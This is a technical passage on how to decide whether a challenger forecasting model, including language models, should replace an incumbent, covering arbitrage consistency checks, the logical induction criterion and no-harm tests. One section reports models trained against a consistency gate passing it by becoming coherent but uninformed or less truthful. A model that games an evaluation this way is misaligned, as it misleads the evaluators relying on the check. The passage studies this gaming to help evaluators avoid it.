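| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P if Q) · F(Q) + F(P if not Q) · (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks had the strongest relation to accuracy on both question sets. The "or", "and-or" and expected evidence checks had little relation to accuracy, and the negation check's relation was positive on one set and negative on the other.

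General ability explains part of the relation, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not much below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than a constant 50% forecast, which left at most 14, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.49 from zero at the usual 5% level.

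### Results on newer models

These were 2024 models, and even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the question sets. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that seven current models pass simple checks in almost all cases. In a harder test, the models gave the probability of an event directly and then in parts that depended on a hidden cause, such as whether a news source was careful. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were clearly less consistent.

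In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a negative return, concerning a stock's next-day return in each of 100 cases. They limited the arbitrageur's total stake to one dollar instead of using a market maker. With this limit, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest amount by which forecasts must be allowed to move, up or down, to make the whole set coherent. For two contradictory forecasts of 50% and 60%, the profit is five cents, because moving each forecast by five points removes the contradiction.

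The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the stock returns, which could distort their accuracy. The profits clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for the Brier scores. A gate based on arbitrage could therefore produce a decision much sooner, but that decision would be based on which model's predictions are more consistent with each other.

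The way the evaluator asks the questions also affects the result. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when it saw all 14 events in one prompt, and increased when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. To use this test as a gate, the evaluator would have to ask both predictors the same questions in the same way, in separate sessions, and check that the questions are related as intended. If a "negation" has slightly different resolution criteria from the original question, a consistent predictor will appear to contradict itself.

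### Removing the contradictions

The arbitrageur's final prices are a coherent set of forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues also tried using them as predictions. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates related ones, gets a base model's forecasts for all of them, and returns the arbitrageur's price for the original question. If the base model gave a question 50% and its negation 60%, ArbitrageForecaster would return 45%. The researchers applied it to GPT-4o mini for up to four rounds, and the table gives the results on the news questions after the fourth.

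| | Base model | Repaired on negation | Repaired on paraphrase | Repaired on both | Repaired on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| V, paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| V, conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| V, average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

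Repairing forecasts for one check reliably improved consistency on that check but had mixed effects on the others. The negation repair removed nearly all negation contradictions, but it doubled those on the conditional check and worsened the Brier score. The paraphrase and expected evidence repairs slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

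This is consistent with the theorem that a coherent set of forecasts can always beat an incoherent one, because the theorem is about the total score on all the related questions, while the experiment measured accuracy only on the original one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a predictor puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one point at 40% and by at least five points at 50%. The smallest repair sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the repair lowers the total squared error from 0.040 to 0.025 but makes the first forecast, which was right, wrong. A repair is especially risky if the related questions get worse answers. In the paper's data, GPT-5.1 with web search had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negated ones.

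Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The last three rows use a small language model they trained to do this.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between events that should sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts coherent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make them coherent | +4.0% | −100% |
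| Trained model that reads the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without reading the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| The same, without a training penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from reading the reasoning, and the penalty for contradictions added no measurable accuracy. The second row shows that using arbitrage as a gate can make forecasts less accurate. If GPT-5.1's original forecasts were the incumbent and its coherent revisions the challenger, the gate would adopt the revisions and the Brier score would get 4% worse.

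### Challengers trained to pass

The correlations above come from forecasters that were not trained on these checks. If developers know that a gate rewards low V, they can reduce V directly, and V may then no longer correlate with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn of this and suggest choosing checks at random or having an adversary look for ones the predictor is likely to fail.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a small language model (Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters) to answer factual questions while penalising it for any profit that an arbitrageur could guarantee. On new material, the typical profit from betting on a statement and its negation fell from 24 cents per dollar staked to 0.3 cents. But in two of the four runs, the model achieved this by becoming less truthful, and its accuracy on simple chains of inference fell to chance. Some of the failed models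 assigned 50% to every statement, while others gave confident answers that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts.

In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known and kept the best version from each run. Eight of ten runs then stayed stable, with 84.8% accuracy on new facts, compared with 83.2% for models trained without the arbitrage penalty. The fix was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy still fell to 51% in one run in four.

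Training for accuracy can also reduce contradictions without targeting them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions. Its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall, although they rose on the negation check. An organisation that wants accurate and coherent challengers should therefore reward them for accuracy and keep its arbitrage checks out of their training.

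### Coherent and uninformed

Secret checks don't help against a predictor that is coherent but knows nothing. The simplest candidate gives 50% to every question. It passes the negation check, because 50% and 50% sum to one, and six of the others. It fails the conditional check, where its forecasts imply that P and Q both happen with probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 25%, while it gives that combination 50%. For this check, the metric is

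V = −2 · ln( √(F(P) · F(Q if P) · F(P and Q)) + √((1 − F(P) · F(Q if P)) · (1 − F(P and Q))) )

With 50% for all three forecasts, V is 0.069, about seven times the threshold. The arbitrageur raises P to 58% and Q if P to 63%, lowers the combination to 37%, and gains 6.9 cents whatever happens. (If P doesn't happen, the market maker cancels the conditional bet.)

Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks would be difficult without a consistent model of the world, but such a model doesn't have to contain any information about the actual world. An uninformed predictor could stay consistent by giving the same probability to every logically possible combination of answers to a fixed set of questions. It would then calculate an event's probability by adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which the event happens. For example, two unrelated yes-or-no questions have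 four combinations, so each would get 25%.

| | Constant 50% | Coherent and uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50% |
| Not P | 50% | 50% |
| Q if P | 50% | 50% |
| P and Q | 50% | 25% |
| P or Q | 50% | 75% |
| V, negation check | 0 | 0 |
| V, conditional check | 0.069 | 0 |

This predictor passes all ten checks because its forecasts come from a probability distribution, and every probability distribution obeys the rules being checked. No other arbitrage check could catch it either, because by a theorem of de Finetti, a set of forecasts allows no guaranteed profit if and only if it fits some probability distribution. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to test language models, but stresses that coherence is not sufficient for good behaviour and that such tests can only complement others. Andrews and Sarkar mention a coherent predictor that is certain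 every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

A gate that selected predictors only by lower V could therefore replace a good incumbent with a useless challenger. Suppose the incumbent gives 90% to events that happen 90% of the time, but 20% to their negations. Its V is 0.02, so it fails the check. Its expected Brier score is 0.09 on the events and 0.10 on the negations. The uninformed challenger has a V of zero, but its Brier score is 0.25 on both.

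### What the metric can do for distant events

Despite this weakness, the metric is one of the few tests available when outcomes are years away. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by 2028. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed the conditional check on 66% of its sets and the negation check on 49%. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's one-day return two, five or ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar staked, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day's return. Nobody yet knows whether consistency on such distant questions correlates with accuracy, because the existing correlations come from questions that resolved within months.

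A high V is more informative than a low one because it proves that some of the predictor's forecasts are wrong and can help to find them. In all seven models that Potash tested, the questions with larger contradictions also had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it was more often the direct answer, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 it was more often the answer built up from parts.

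An organisation can therefore use the metric to decide that a challenger needs fixing, but a low V is not sufficient reason to adopt it. Before adopting a challenger for long-range forecasts, the organisation could require both a better score on questions that resolve soon and a low V on the distant ones. A challenger could still pass both tests if its forecasts for next month were accurate and its forecasts for 2035 were consistent with each other but uninformed.

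## The logical induction criterion used as a gate

Arbitrage tests need no outcomes, but they can't detect a predictor that is consistent but wrong. The logical induction criterion, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, covers both inconsistency and inaccuracy. A predictor meets it if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from its prices at limited risk. A gate that adopts a challenger only if it exploits the incumbent in this way would never replace an incumbent that meets the criterion, but no finite record can show whether an incumbent meets it.

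### Prices, proofs and traders

The criterion concerns probabilities for sentences in a formal language, such as "the millionth digit of π is 7". Each day, a program publishes the price of a ticket on every sentence, and a deductive process adds sentences to a list of established facts. The list for day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. This list serves the same purpose as resolved questions do for an ordinary forecaster.

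A trader's strategy for day n can use all prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce that strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The strategy must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the trade. The Brier bet is continuous because it shrinks to zero as the price approaches the trader's forecast. A rule that buys one ticket when the price is below the forecast and sells one when it is above is not continuous, though a trader can approximate it by shrinking its orders near the forecast. Without continuity, there may be no workable price. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it when the price is 50 cents or more. That trader would profit at every possible price.

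Many sentences stay unproved for a long time, so the definition has to value tickets that have not yet paid out. It considers every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the established facts and the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and each labelling gives the trader's holdings a plausible value. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents, for five dollars in total. At first the plausible values range from −$5 to +$15. Once the established facts include "A or B", at least ten tickets must pay, so the lowest plausible value rises to +$5, even if nobody ever proves A or B separately.

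A trader exploits the prices if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit over time. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computer program produces a logical inductor.

### How the construction works

Suppose first that there is only one trader, and the program knows its strategy for the day. An adjustment rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of tickets the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between zero and one dollar. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot profit. For example, if the trader makes Brier bets on a forecast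 of 70%, the price is 70 cents.

The program approximates such prices by brute-force search, closely enough that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's gains over all days therefore total less than one dollar.

The program deals with every trader at once by combining them into one. It lists all efficiently computable traders, and trader k joins on day k. The program runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, starting at $1. A copy shrinks any trade that could take its losses past b, and stops permanently once the original trader's plausible losses reach b. The copy of trader k with budget b trades at a fraction 2^−(k+b) of full size. The program then sets prices against the sum of all these trades.

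If trader k could exploit the prices, its losses would be limited, so for some budget b its copy would never have to restrict its trades. That copy's profit would have no upper limit, even at the reduced size. All the other copies together can lose at most two dollars, so the combined trader would make an unlimited profit, which contradicts the one-dollar limit.

The same sums give a limit for each trader. If trader k joins on day k and its plausible losses always stay below b dollars, then

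profit of trader k < 3 · 2^(k+b)

If b is $1, the first trader on the list can win less than $12, the tenth less than $6,144, and the thirtieth less than about $6.4 billion.

### What the gate would decide

To use the criterion as a gate, an organisation treats the challenger as a trader and adopts it if the challenger exploits the incumbent. An efficiently computable challenger can never exploit an incumbent that is a logical inductor. An incumbent built by the method above already contains a copy of the challenger with a budget, and its prices take that copy's bets into account.

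Suppose the incumbent meets the criterion and keeps its prices between 1% and 99%, each question resolves before the next bet, and the challenger places Kelly bets starting with one dollar. The challenger can lose no more than that dollar, so the criterion implies that its wealth has some upper limit C. Replacing the incumbent could therefore still improve the total log score, but never by more than ln C, however many questions follow.

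For the thirtieth trader on the list, $6.4 billion corresponds to a lead of 22.6 nats, and each further place on the list adds about 0.7 nats. If a challenger's total lead is limited, its average lead shrinks towards zero or below, so a score gate with a fixed positive margin would eventually reject it for good. A similar argument with small stakes applies to the Brier score.

If the incumbent is not a logical inductor, some efficient trader exploits it, but that trader may be a poor replacement. For example, when the true probability is 60%, a forecaster that assigns 90% can make unlimited profit against an incumbent that assigns 50%, as long as the forecaster stakes a small enough share of its money each time. Exploitation implies a better log score only if the challenger uses full Kelly stakes.

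### From theorems to observed events

In the original definition, the deductive process is itself a computation, which suits mathematics better than weather or elections. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the sentences could instead describe something like the bits of a webcam image, but they leave the details to later work. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) extends the method to sequences of observations that may be random. Its traders, called gamblers, see past observations as well as past forecasts. A forecaster dominates a gambler if the gambler cannot make an unlimited profit without also risking unlimited debt. Kosoy proves that for any list of gamblers, even an infinite one, some forecaster dominates them all. The proof uses budgets and fixed points much as the original does, but it doesn't supply a program.

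A gambler may know only part of the truth. Kosoy represents this partial knowledge as an incomplete model, which is a convex set of probability distributions. One example contains every distribution in which every second observation repeats the one before it. The forecasts will converge to this repetition even if the other observations follow a very complex pattern. Another example is a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random one 30% of the time, so every reading always has a probability of at least 10%. An organisation with such a forecaster could benefit from a challenger that could predict one regularity and nothing else, without replacing the forecaster.

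Questions that resolve slowly delay this process. To stay within a budget, the gamblers in the proof place a new bet only when the best and worst possible results of their earlier bets are at most one dollar apart. If questions take ten years to resolve, a gambler may bet only once a decade.

### All efficient strategies at once

A score gate compares the average scores of two predictors, whereas the logical induction criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, including those that could never serve as predictors. Garrabrant and colleagues derive most properties of logical inductors by describing, for each one, a trader that would get rich if that property failed.

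If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If a program can quickly list sets of three sentences, with exactly one true sentence in each set, the sum of each set's prices must approach one dollar, because a trader could profit each time it didn't. If a program can quickly list theorems with extremely long proofs, the price of the nth theorem on day n must approach one dollar, long before the proof arrives, because a trader could otherwise buy each theorem cheaply and wait for its proof. If no efficient rule can pick out digits of π that are more likely than others to be 7, the price of "this digit is 7" must approach 10 cents for digits too far along to compute in time.

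A score gate could find each of these faults only if someone happened to propose a challenger without it.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose an incumbent always forecasts 60%, and the event happens 60% of the time overall. But it happens 80% of the time on every fifth question and 55% of the time on the others. A challenger has noticed the pattern on every fifth question but is badly wrong on the rest.

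| | Every fifth question | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 80% | 55% | 60% |
| Incumbent's forecast | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Challenger's forecast | 80% | 40% | 48% on average |
| Incumbent's expected Brier score | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Challenger's expected Brier score | 0.160 | 0.270 | 0.248 |
| Profit from buying one ticket on every fifth question | 20 cents | no bet | 4 cents |

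A score gate rightly keeps the incumbent, and the incumbent passes an overall calibration check, but its error remains. A trader that bets only on every fifth question, with Kelly stakes, would typically turn $1 into $20 in about 33 bets, or 165 questions. Its wealth would then keep growing, so the incumbent isn't a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general result about such errors. Let pᵢ be the price of question i and yᵢ its outcome, and let an efficient rule give each question a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The rule may use the prices, and its weights must add up to infinity. The average error on the questions it picks out is

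Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

If a logical inductor sets the prices, this average comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. In the example, a rule that picks every fifth question gives an average that stays near −0.20.

The average converges to zero if an efficient program can determine the answer to each chosen question before the inductor has to price the next one. Without such feedback, it may keep fluctuating. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where an unpredictable digit of π determines whether a block's sentences are all true or all false. The right price is 50 cents throughout. But at the end of a long block of true sentences, nearly everything priced at 50 cents has turned out true, so the forecaster looks badly calibrated. Hundreds of questions that depend on one election pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

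The criterion also covers errors so rare that most organisations would be right to ignore them. Suppose the incumbent is exactly right except on questions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it forecasts 60% and the event happens 80% of the time. In the first million questions, it makes this mistake 20 times. A perfect challenger's average Brier lead would be less than one millionth, so no score gate with a reasonable margin would switch. Yet a trader that bet only on those questions would see its profit grow without limit. It would typically need 33 of them to reach $20, and the 33rd is question 4.3 billion.

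### No finite record can decide

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a predictor's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the criterion. A logical inductor could set every price to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, although traders would make a great deal of money that day. A program that published random prices for a thousand years and then switched to the construction above would also be a logical inductor.

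Any record an organisation could collect is therefore compatible with the incumbent either meeting or failing the criterion. Its prices so far could be the start of a logical inductor, or of a sequence that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. A score gate gives an answer after 100 questions, though sometimes a wrong one. The criterion gives an answer only through a proof about the program that sets the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues provide such a proof for their own program, but an organisation cannot provide one for a committee of people.

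### Is a guarantee in the limit worth having?

Critics argue that this makes the criterion too weak to identify good predictors. The guarantee applies to each trader separately, and there may be no day by which the prices are nearly right for all of them. On day n, the program has taken account of only the first n traders, all of which could be useless. If it stopped adding traders after some astronomically large number, it would no longer meet the criterion, even though its prices would not change within anyone's lifetime. Critics compare the criterion to solving an equation by trying every fraction in turn, which eventually gets as close to the solution as desired, although people use Newton's method instead.

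Defenders reply that no predictor can learn all patterns by the same deadline. If two hypotheses first disagree about the millionth question, no earlier evidence can separate them. Bayesian inference has the same limitation, since it takes longer to learn a hypothesis with a lower prior probability. Defenders also point out that trying every fraction will obviously work, whereas it was not obvious that a logical inductor could exist.

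For a gate, the better defence is that the construction provides more than the criterion requires. It limits each trader's profit by an amount that depends on the trader's place in the list, and whoever builds the list can put the simplest or most relevant traders first. The choice of list and weights therefore matters more than the criterion itself, which treats every order alike.

Even with a good list, the construction limits the size of the losses but gives no date by which they will end. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer program can compute, for every theorem, a day after which the theorem's price will stay above 99 cents, or above any other level below one dollar. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible.

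The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches through possible price lists one by one, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its runtime "abysmal". They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal method that no computer can run. The basic idea of that theory, rewarding accurate experts and penalising complex ones, is still common in practical statistics. They suggest trying a small version of their algorithm, with fast traders in a limited domain and approximate prices, but did not test one.

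### Running time and stronger challengers

The class of traders depends on the chosen limit on running time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) state in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit would give a faster inductor that misses more patterns.

Over a finite period, a limit on traders' running time excludes no trading strategy. Suppose the incumbent priced 100 resolved questions at 50 cents each. A very fast program with the 100 correct answers written into it would have doubled its money every time. Some efficient trader would therefore have made a large profit on any finite record, which is no evidence against the incumbent. A finite test is informative only if the evaluator names the traders before the outcomes are known.

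The challenger is often a larger model with more computing power than the incumbent. Kosoy notes that a forecaster always takes more computation than any of the hypotheses it learns from, so an incumbent can't be expected to match a challenger with more computing power. Suppose the incumbent has no time to compute a digit of π and prices each of the ten possibilities at 10 cents. A challenger with enough time buys the winning ticket for 10 cents and makes 90. The incumbent's prices were reasonable given its limits, but the organisation should still switch if it can supply the extra computation. A score gate would quickly lead to the same decision, because the challenger leads by 2.3 nats on every digit.

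Even a huge language model is efficiently computable in the formal sense if it spends a fixed amount of time on each question, so a logical inductor would eventually match it. But suppose the builder weights each trader by 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each is a program of about 16 trillion bits, so the inductor could fall about 11 trillion nats behind it. At the running example's average of 0.0216 nats a question, falling that far behind would take roughly 500 trillion questions. A useful version has to include the challenger explicitly and give it a substantial weight.

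### A finite version

An organisation that wants a test it can run has to replace each unlimited part of the criterion with a specific choice. The right-hand column gives one example.

| | Full criterion | Finite version |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | every efficiently computable one | 100 named in advance, including the challenger |
| Budget | any finite amount | $1 each |
| Horizon | forever | 1,000 questions |
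| Loss limit | any finite amount | the incumbent fails if a trader's wealth reaches $2,000 |

The loss limit is set as high as $2,000 to account for the number of traders. If the incumbent's probabilities are correct, Ville's inequality implies that each trader has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of ever turning $1 into $2,000, so the chance that any of the 100 does so is at most 5%. The higher limit makes the test slower for each trader. In the running example, the challenger needs about 352 questions to reach $2,000, compared with 139 to reach $20. The trader that bets on every fifth question would need about 415. The trader that bets on questions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gets only ten bets within the horizon and would typically end with about $2.50, too little for the incumbent's errors on those rare questions to count against it.

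A trader that reaches the limit has shown that some of the incumbent's prices are wrong, but the trader may not be a predictor. If the winner is the rule about every fifth question, the organisation can correct those prices and keep the incumbent for the rest. If the winner is the challenger, the organisation still has to compare scores, for the same reasons as in any direct bet.

The organisation can also build a new incumbent from the list, by setting prices at which the traders' combined trade cannot profit. Let bₖ be the budget of trader k and wₖ the weight of its trades. The weighted profits of all the traders then add up to at most zero. None can lose more than its budget, so for every trader

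profit of trader k ≤ (Σ_{j≠k} wⱼbⱼ) / wₖ

With 100 traders, equal weights and budgets of $1, no trader can win more than $99, so such an incumbent would always pass the test in the table. A market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth has the same limit, although the traders here don't have to be predictors. If the organisation gives the challenger a weight of 50 and every other trader a weight of 1, the challenger can win at most $1.98 and each other trader at most $148. These limits ignore rounding in the prices. The incumbent also has to run every trader's strategy before it can quote a price.

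The limits hold only for traders on the list, which doesn't yet include next year's challengers. Garrabrant and colleagues' construction always leaves room for another trader by halving the weight for each new one. With these weights and budgets of $1, the first trader can win at most $1, the second $3 and the tenth $1,023, so a late challenger can win far more from the incumbent before the prices fully reflect its information.

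## Tests that ask whether the new predictor would harm decisions

A wrong forecast does an organisation no harm if it leads to the same action as the right one. Echenique and Shmaya (2007) used this idea in *You won't harm me if you fool me* to design a test for new theories. A true theory always passes, and a false one can pass only if acting on it would do no substantial harm compared with acting on the decision maker's existing theory.

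Earlier tests were designed to keep ignorant experts out altogether, but an ignorant expert can pass almost any test that a true expert always passes. Shmaya (2008) proved one of the most general versions of this result in *Many inspections are manipulable*. An evaluator can still try to limit the damage that ignorant experts do.

### The no-harm test

In Echenique and Shmaya's model, a decision maker chooses an action in each period and then learns the outcome, and her payoff depends on both. Her initial theory, the incumbent, gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. An expert offers her a second theory, the challenger. Their result applies to a very patient decision maker, for whom losses over a limited number of periods hardly matter.

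The test uses a likelihood ratio:

L = (incumbent's probability for all outcomes so far) / (challenger's probability for the same outcomes)

L is also the wealth of a bettor who starts with one dollar and uses the incumbent's probabilities to place Kelly bets at the challenger's prices. As Stewart summarises the result, a false theory can harm a patient decision maker only if the likelihood ratio is unbounded. The test therefore adopts the challenger unless L grows without limit.

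A true challenger passes because nobody can expect to profit from correct prices. By Ville's inequality, the chance that L ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c (1 in 1,000 for c = 1,000), so the chance that it grows without bound is zero.

Suppose the incumbent is right and the challenger is wrong. Each question on which their forecasts differ by d adds at least 2d² nats to log L on average. If the forecasts kept differing substantially, L would grow without limit and the challenger would fail. A false challenger can therefore pass only if its forecasts move ever closer to the incumbent's, and then the two theories recommend actions with almost the same expected payoff.

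Olszewski and Peski write in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* that the paper's formal proof uses Lebesgue's decomposition theorem, which here divides all infinite sequences of outcomes into two sets. The challenger gives the first set zero probability, and the test rejects the challenger if the actual sequence falls in that set. Within the second set, the challenger gives some probability to everything that the incumbent considers possible, which makes their forecasts converge.

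Stewart's own test can make the opposite error by failing a true expert whose forecasts the tester soon matches. A patient tester loses little by ignoring such an expert. To pass, the expert's forecasts must have a higher likelihood than the tester's and must keep differing from them. Without the second condition, an ignorant expert could pass by making different forecasts until it was ahead by luck and then copying the tester forever. The no-harm test would pass that expert, because copying the tester does no further harm.

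### Who judges the harm

The guarantee concerns the harm that the incumbent theory expects. If that theory is wrong, a challenger can pass and still cause real losses.

Suppose the incumbent always forecasts 60%, the challenger always forecasts 70%, and the event happens 66% of the time. The challenger has the better log score, so L falls towards zero and the challenger passes. But an organisation deciding whether to buy tickets at 68 cents would buy them based on the challenger's forecast and lose an average of two cents per ticket. It would not have bought them based on the incumbent's forecast. The guarantee doesn't cover this loss because the incumbent assigned zero probability to a long-run frequency of 66%.

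The test also gives a result only after infinitely many outcomes. A practical version could adopt the challenger provisionally and drop it if L reaches 20, which would wrongly reject a true challenger at most 5% of the time. If the true frequency is 60%, L typically takes about 133 questions to reach 20. With tickets at 69 cents, following the challenger's advice would lose nine cents a question on average, or about $12 before the organisation drops it.

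### Testers with different initial theories

Echenique and Shmaya also consider a society of decision makers who start from different theories and each apply a no-harm test. In some cases, the society as a whole accepts true theories and rejects false ones. In others, it rejects most theories, whether true or false.

A challenger can fail even when its probabilities are correct. Suppose it correctly gives 50% to each of ten yes-or-no outcomes. Each of 1,024 testers is certain of a different sequence of outcomes and starts with $1, betting everything at the challenger's prices. Exactly one tester will predict all ten outcomes and finish with $1,024. Each tester has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting the first five right, which raises their wealth to $32. But if any tester can veto the challenger once their wealth passes $20, the challenger is certain to fail.

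The testers' average wealth in this example is one dollar, so a society that pooled their bets would accept the true theory. An organisation whose departments each have their own model has the same choice. It can give every department a veto, or it can test the challenger against a weighted mixture of the departments' models.

A society of testers can also reject an inaccurate challenger that some of its members would pass. Suppose 99 testers each believe the frequency is a different constant, from 1% to 99%, and the true frequency is 60%. A challenger that always forecasts 70% passes the test of the member who believes 90%, but the member who believes 60% eventually rejects it. A challenger that always forecasts 60% passes every member's test.

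### Measuring harm by actual payoffs

Olszewski and Peski define a contract with a forecaster as safe if, whatever the outcomes, the organisation's payoff falls at most a small amount below what its default actions would have earned. This definition of harm does not use anyone's beliefs.

In one arrangement, an organisation offers a forecaster a menu of contracts, each with a different trial period. The forecaster chooses one, and the organisation can't dismiss it until that period ends. After that, the organisation permanently dismisses the forecaster if the average payoff from following its advice, counted from the start, no longer covers its fee. The forecaster also gets a small share of any gains, which gives it a reason to be honest. If only long-run averages matter, the organisation earns almost as much from an informed forecaster as it would if the forecaster revealed what it knew,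 and an uninformed forecaster can't reduce the organisation's long-run average payoff.

When the payoff is the improvement in the Brier score, the dismissal rule becomes a score threshold. If the default is to forecast 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, and the fee is equivalent to 0.02, the organisation keeps the forecaster as long as its average Brier score is below 0.23. The margin of 0.02 is the fee for using the new forecaster, expressed in units of the score.

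The guarantee depends on how much the organisation discounts future payoffs. If it discounts them at a fixed rate, no menu can be both safe and nearly as profitable as full information. As discounting becomes negligible, a suitable menu exists again, but only if the organisation can rehire a forecaster after a period without its forecasts. Otherwise, the organisation permanently loses a good forecaster that has an early run of bad luck.

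### The decisions behind a score

A score gate also measures usefulness for decisions, but for a fixed mixture of them. Ehm and colleagues showed that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum over decisions with different probability thresholds. Two scores that weight these decisions differently can therefore rank the same predictors differently.

In the earlier example, an event happens 5% of the time, and one predictor gives it a probability of 0.1% while another gives it 12%. An organisation can take two precautions, each of which prevents a one-dollar loss if the event happens. The first costs one cent, so it is worth taking if the probability is above 1%. The second costs ten cents, so the threshold is 10%.

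| | Precaution costing 1 cent | Precaution costing 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor at 0.1% | not taken, 0 | not taken, 0 |
| Predictor at 12% | taken, +4 cents | taken, −5 cents |
| Weight under the Brier score | 1 | 1 |
| Weight under the log score | 9.1 | 1 |

The 12% forecast comes out one cent behind with the Brier score's equal weights, but about 31 cents ahead with the log score's weights. The full scores add up such comparisons over every threshold between 0.1% and 12%, and they rank the two predictors the same way this table does.

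An organisation that makes only one of these decisions should choose a predictor by that decision's payoff. If it makes both, it should weight each by how often it arises and how much money is at stake. For example, if the one-cent precaution comes up twice as often as the other decision, the 12% predictor earns an average of one cent per decision, even though its Brier score is worse.

### Better for every decision

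A provider that sells forecasts to many customers may not know what decisions they make. The safest challenger to adopt is one that gives customers who trust their forecasts at least as high an expected payoff as the current predictor does, whatever decision they face. If both predictors are calibrated, such a challenger dominates the current one in the order that the statistician David Blackwell defined in the early 1950s.

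In the earlier example, where an event happens 80% of the time on every fifth question and 55% of the time on the others, the constant forecast of 60% is calibrated. A predictor that forecasts 80% on every fifth question and 55% on the others is also calibrated, and it dominates the constant forecast. A trader who has to buy or sell a ticket at 70 cents earns an average of 14 cents with the more informative forecasts and 10 cents with the constant forecast. At 50 cents, the trader buys every time with either predictor and earns the same amount.

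A calibrated predictor dominates another exactly when its average of max(t − forecast, 0) is at least as large for every price t. This average is the expected profit from selling a ticket at price t whenever the forecast is below t, so checking every price covers every other kind of decision.

For many pairs of predictors, this condition fails whichever one is the replacement. Suppose an event happens half the time. The first predictor identifies some cases where the event is certain, so it gives 100% on a quarter of the questions and 33% on the rest. The second identifies some cases where the event is impossible, so it gives 0% on a quarter of the questions and 67% on the rest. Both are calibrated. The table shows the average profit from buying a ticket when the forecast is above the price and selling one when it is below.

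| | First predictor (100% or 33%) | Second predictor (0% or 67%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Profit at a price of 20 cents | 30 cents | 40 cents |
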